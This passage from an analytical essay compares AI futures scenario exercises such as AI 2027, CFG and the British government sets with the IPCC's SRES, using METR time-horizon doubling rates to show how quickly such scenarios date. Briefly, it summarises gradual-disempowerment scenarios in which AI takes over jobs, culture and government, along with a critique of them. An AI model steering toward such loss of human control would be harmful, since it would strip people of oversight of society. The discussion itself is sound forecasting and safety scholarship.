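SRES appeared four years after the IPCC asked for it and ran to 2100. The AI exercises were quicker, but they used up a much larger part of the period they described:

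| Exercise | Start to publication | Start to end date | Share used up |
|---|---|---|---|
| SRES | 4 years | 104 years | 4% |
| Centre for Future Generations | 11 months | 6 years 5 months | 14% |
| First British set | about 21 months | about 7½ years | 23% |
| AI 2027, up to the end of 2027 | 15 months | 4 years | 31% |

The starting point for the British row is mid-2023. Most of that delay came after officials had developed the scenarios, which they did in time for the November 2023 summit. CFG gives no exact end date, but its criteria refer to what might happen "this decade", so the table uses the end of 2030.

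An uncertainty can be resolved while a team is still building its scenarios. CFG's list of parameters included the outcome of the American presidential election, which was unknown when the project started in August 2024. Voters settled it three months later, while the team was still at work. CFG updated its scenarios as events occurred, until a cutoff of April 2025, three months before publication.

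METR's time horizon gives a rough idea of how far AI itself moves during such a project. The original estimate of the doubling time was seven months. Kokotajlo used four in April 2026, and METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) found 89 days for the period since 2024. An exercise that started today and took as long as one of the earlier ones would see this many doublings before publication, with the total growth in brackets:

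| Length of exercise | Doubling every 7 months | Every 4 months | Every 89 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 months, like CFG's | 1.6 (3×) | 2.8 (7×) | 3.8 (14×) |
| 15 months, like AI 2027 | 2.1 (4×) | 3.8 (13×) | 5.1 (35×) |
| 21 months, like the first British set | 3 (8×) | 5.3 (38×) | 7.2 (150×) |
| 4 years, like SRES | 6.9 (120×) | 12 (4,100×) | 16.4 (90,000×) |

The bottom right-hand figure is not a reliable forecast, because a trend measured over two years may not last another four. But even the slowest doubling time makes a four-year project impractical, because a team that started when AI could do one-hour tasks would publish when AI could do tasks that take three working weeks.

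The team might not even be able to measure the change. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) calls measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. The British government quotes 12 hours for February 2026, which is less than half a doubling below that limit. The estimates also depend on statistical choices. In March, a correction cut the values for recent models by up to 20%, or about a third of a doubling. The correction has little effect on the seven-month trend but more on a trend fitted to only two years of models.

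Dates also matter more for AI than for emissions, because the effects of an AI breakthrough depend more on what else is happening at the time. Carbon dioxide accumulates in the air, so emitting a tonne a few years later makes little difference to the climate of 2100. In *Scenarios of AI and Scenarios of the Society*, Virmajoki and Laakkonen (2024) give the contrasting example of the atomic bomb. If scientists had made it possible in the early 1930s, during the Depression and as Hitler was coming to power, several countries might have had it before the war began. They suggest writing one set of scenarios for AI and another for society, then placing each AI scenario in each society. Three AI paths and four societies would give 12 combinations, much as the IPCC's matrix combines storylines with levels of warming. The method is still useful when AI moves faster than expected, because the team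 can move the breakthrough to an earlier year and ask who is in government then.

### What to fix early and what to leave loose

In SRES, the population and income targets were the hardest part to revise because six modelling groups depended on them, but they were also the numbers least likely to change much in four years. By contrast, AI teams that fix a date or a level of capability early are committing to the assumptions that change fastest. The British government's 2026 update tries to avoid this by describing what people will still do better than AI in 2030, instead of following individual models that could soon be out of date.

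Another solution is to tie the plot to capabilities. A writer can say that a government takes control of the leading company "once AI can do a month of programming on its own" and let a model estimate the year. If the doubling time changes from seven months to four, the modeller recalculates the dates and the plot stays the same. This works only for events that capability triggers. Election dates and the time it takes to build a power station don't depend on the doubling time, so a faster trajectory changes the order of these events relative to the AI milestones. Someone still has to reread the story after each rerun to check that it makes sense.

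CFG's yes-or-no parameters have no dates to revise, but they can hide important changes. CFG counts AI research as automated when AI can speed up the whole process at least threefold. METR's estimate of a doubled pace at Anthropic isn't quite the same measure, but it suggests that the answer is still "no", as it was in August 2024. A policymaker would want to know that the speed-up had come most of the way to the threshold. The AI Futures Model shows gradual change better because its inputs are quantities, and the team can rerun it in the week that new data arrive.

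Forecasters who work with quantities can also be surprised. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi recalls that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. thezvi judges METR's finding to be several months ahead of AI 2027's timeline, whereas in August the AI Futures Project had put the world at about 75% of AI 2027's pace. The two claims use different measures, and the evidence from unreleased models was not public in August. A team that had based its scenario on either pace would now have to decide whether to start again.

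A trend line gives no reason for the trend to break. Jedlička makes a related criticism of scenarios in which people gradually lose control of society, such as those of Kasirzadeh and of Kulveit and colleagues. In these accounts, AI takes over jobs, culture and government, and each loss makes the next one easier. Nearly all the feedback reinforces the decline. Jedlička objects that people would notice and resist. He lists mechanisms that could change the trajectory, including protest movements and the opposition they provoke, countries that adopt AI at different speeds, and individuals who resent being pushed to use it.

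The cancelled data centres and the companies' pauses support his claim that people react, but not his further claim that gradual scenarios are therefore improbable, because the reaction could be too weak to prevent them. Resistance could also make things worse, for example if protests in one country move the data centres to a place with fewer rules. He doesn't estimate how strong his mechanisms are, so they add possible futures without showing which are likely.

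A story can include such a reaction before anyone knows how to measure it, while a modeller can start to put numbers on it once it has happened a few times. The pauses of 2026 provide a first few durations, and the cancelled projects provide an amount of lost investment, which Cunningham and colleagues estimate at $85 billion over three years. A modeller could use these figures to add a brake to the research loop, with a monthly chance of an incident and a distribution of pause lengths. That chance would probably have to rise with capability, but a handful of incidents in one year is very little evidence for how steeply.
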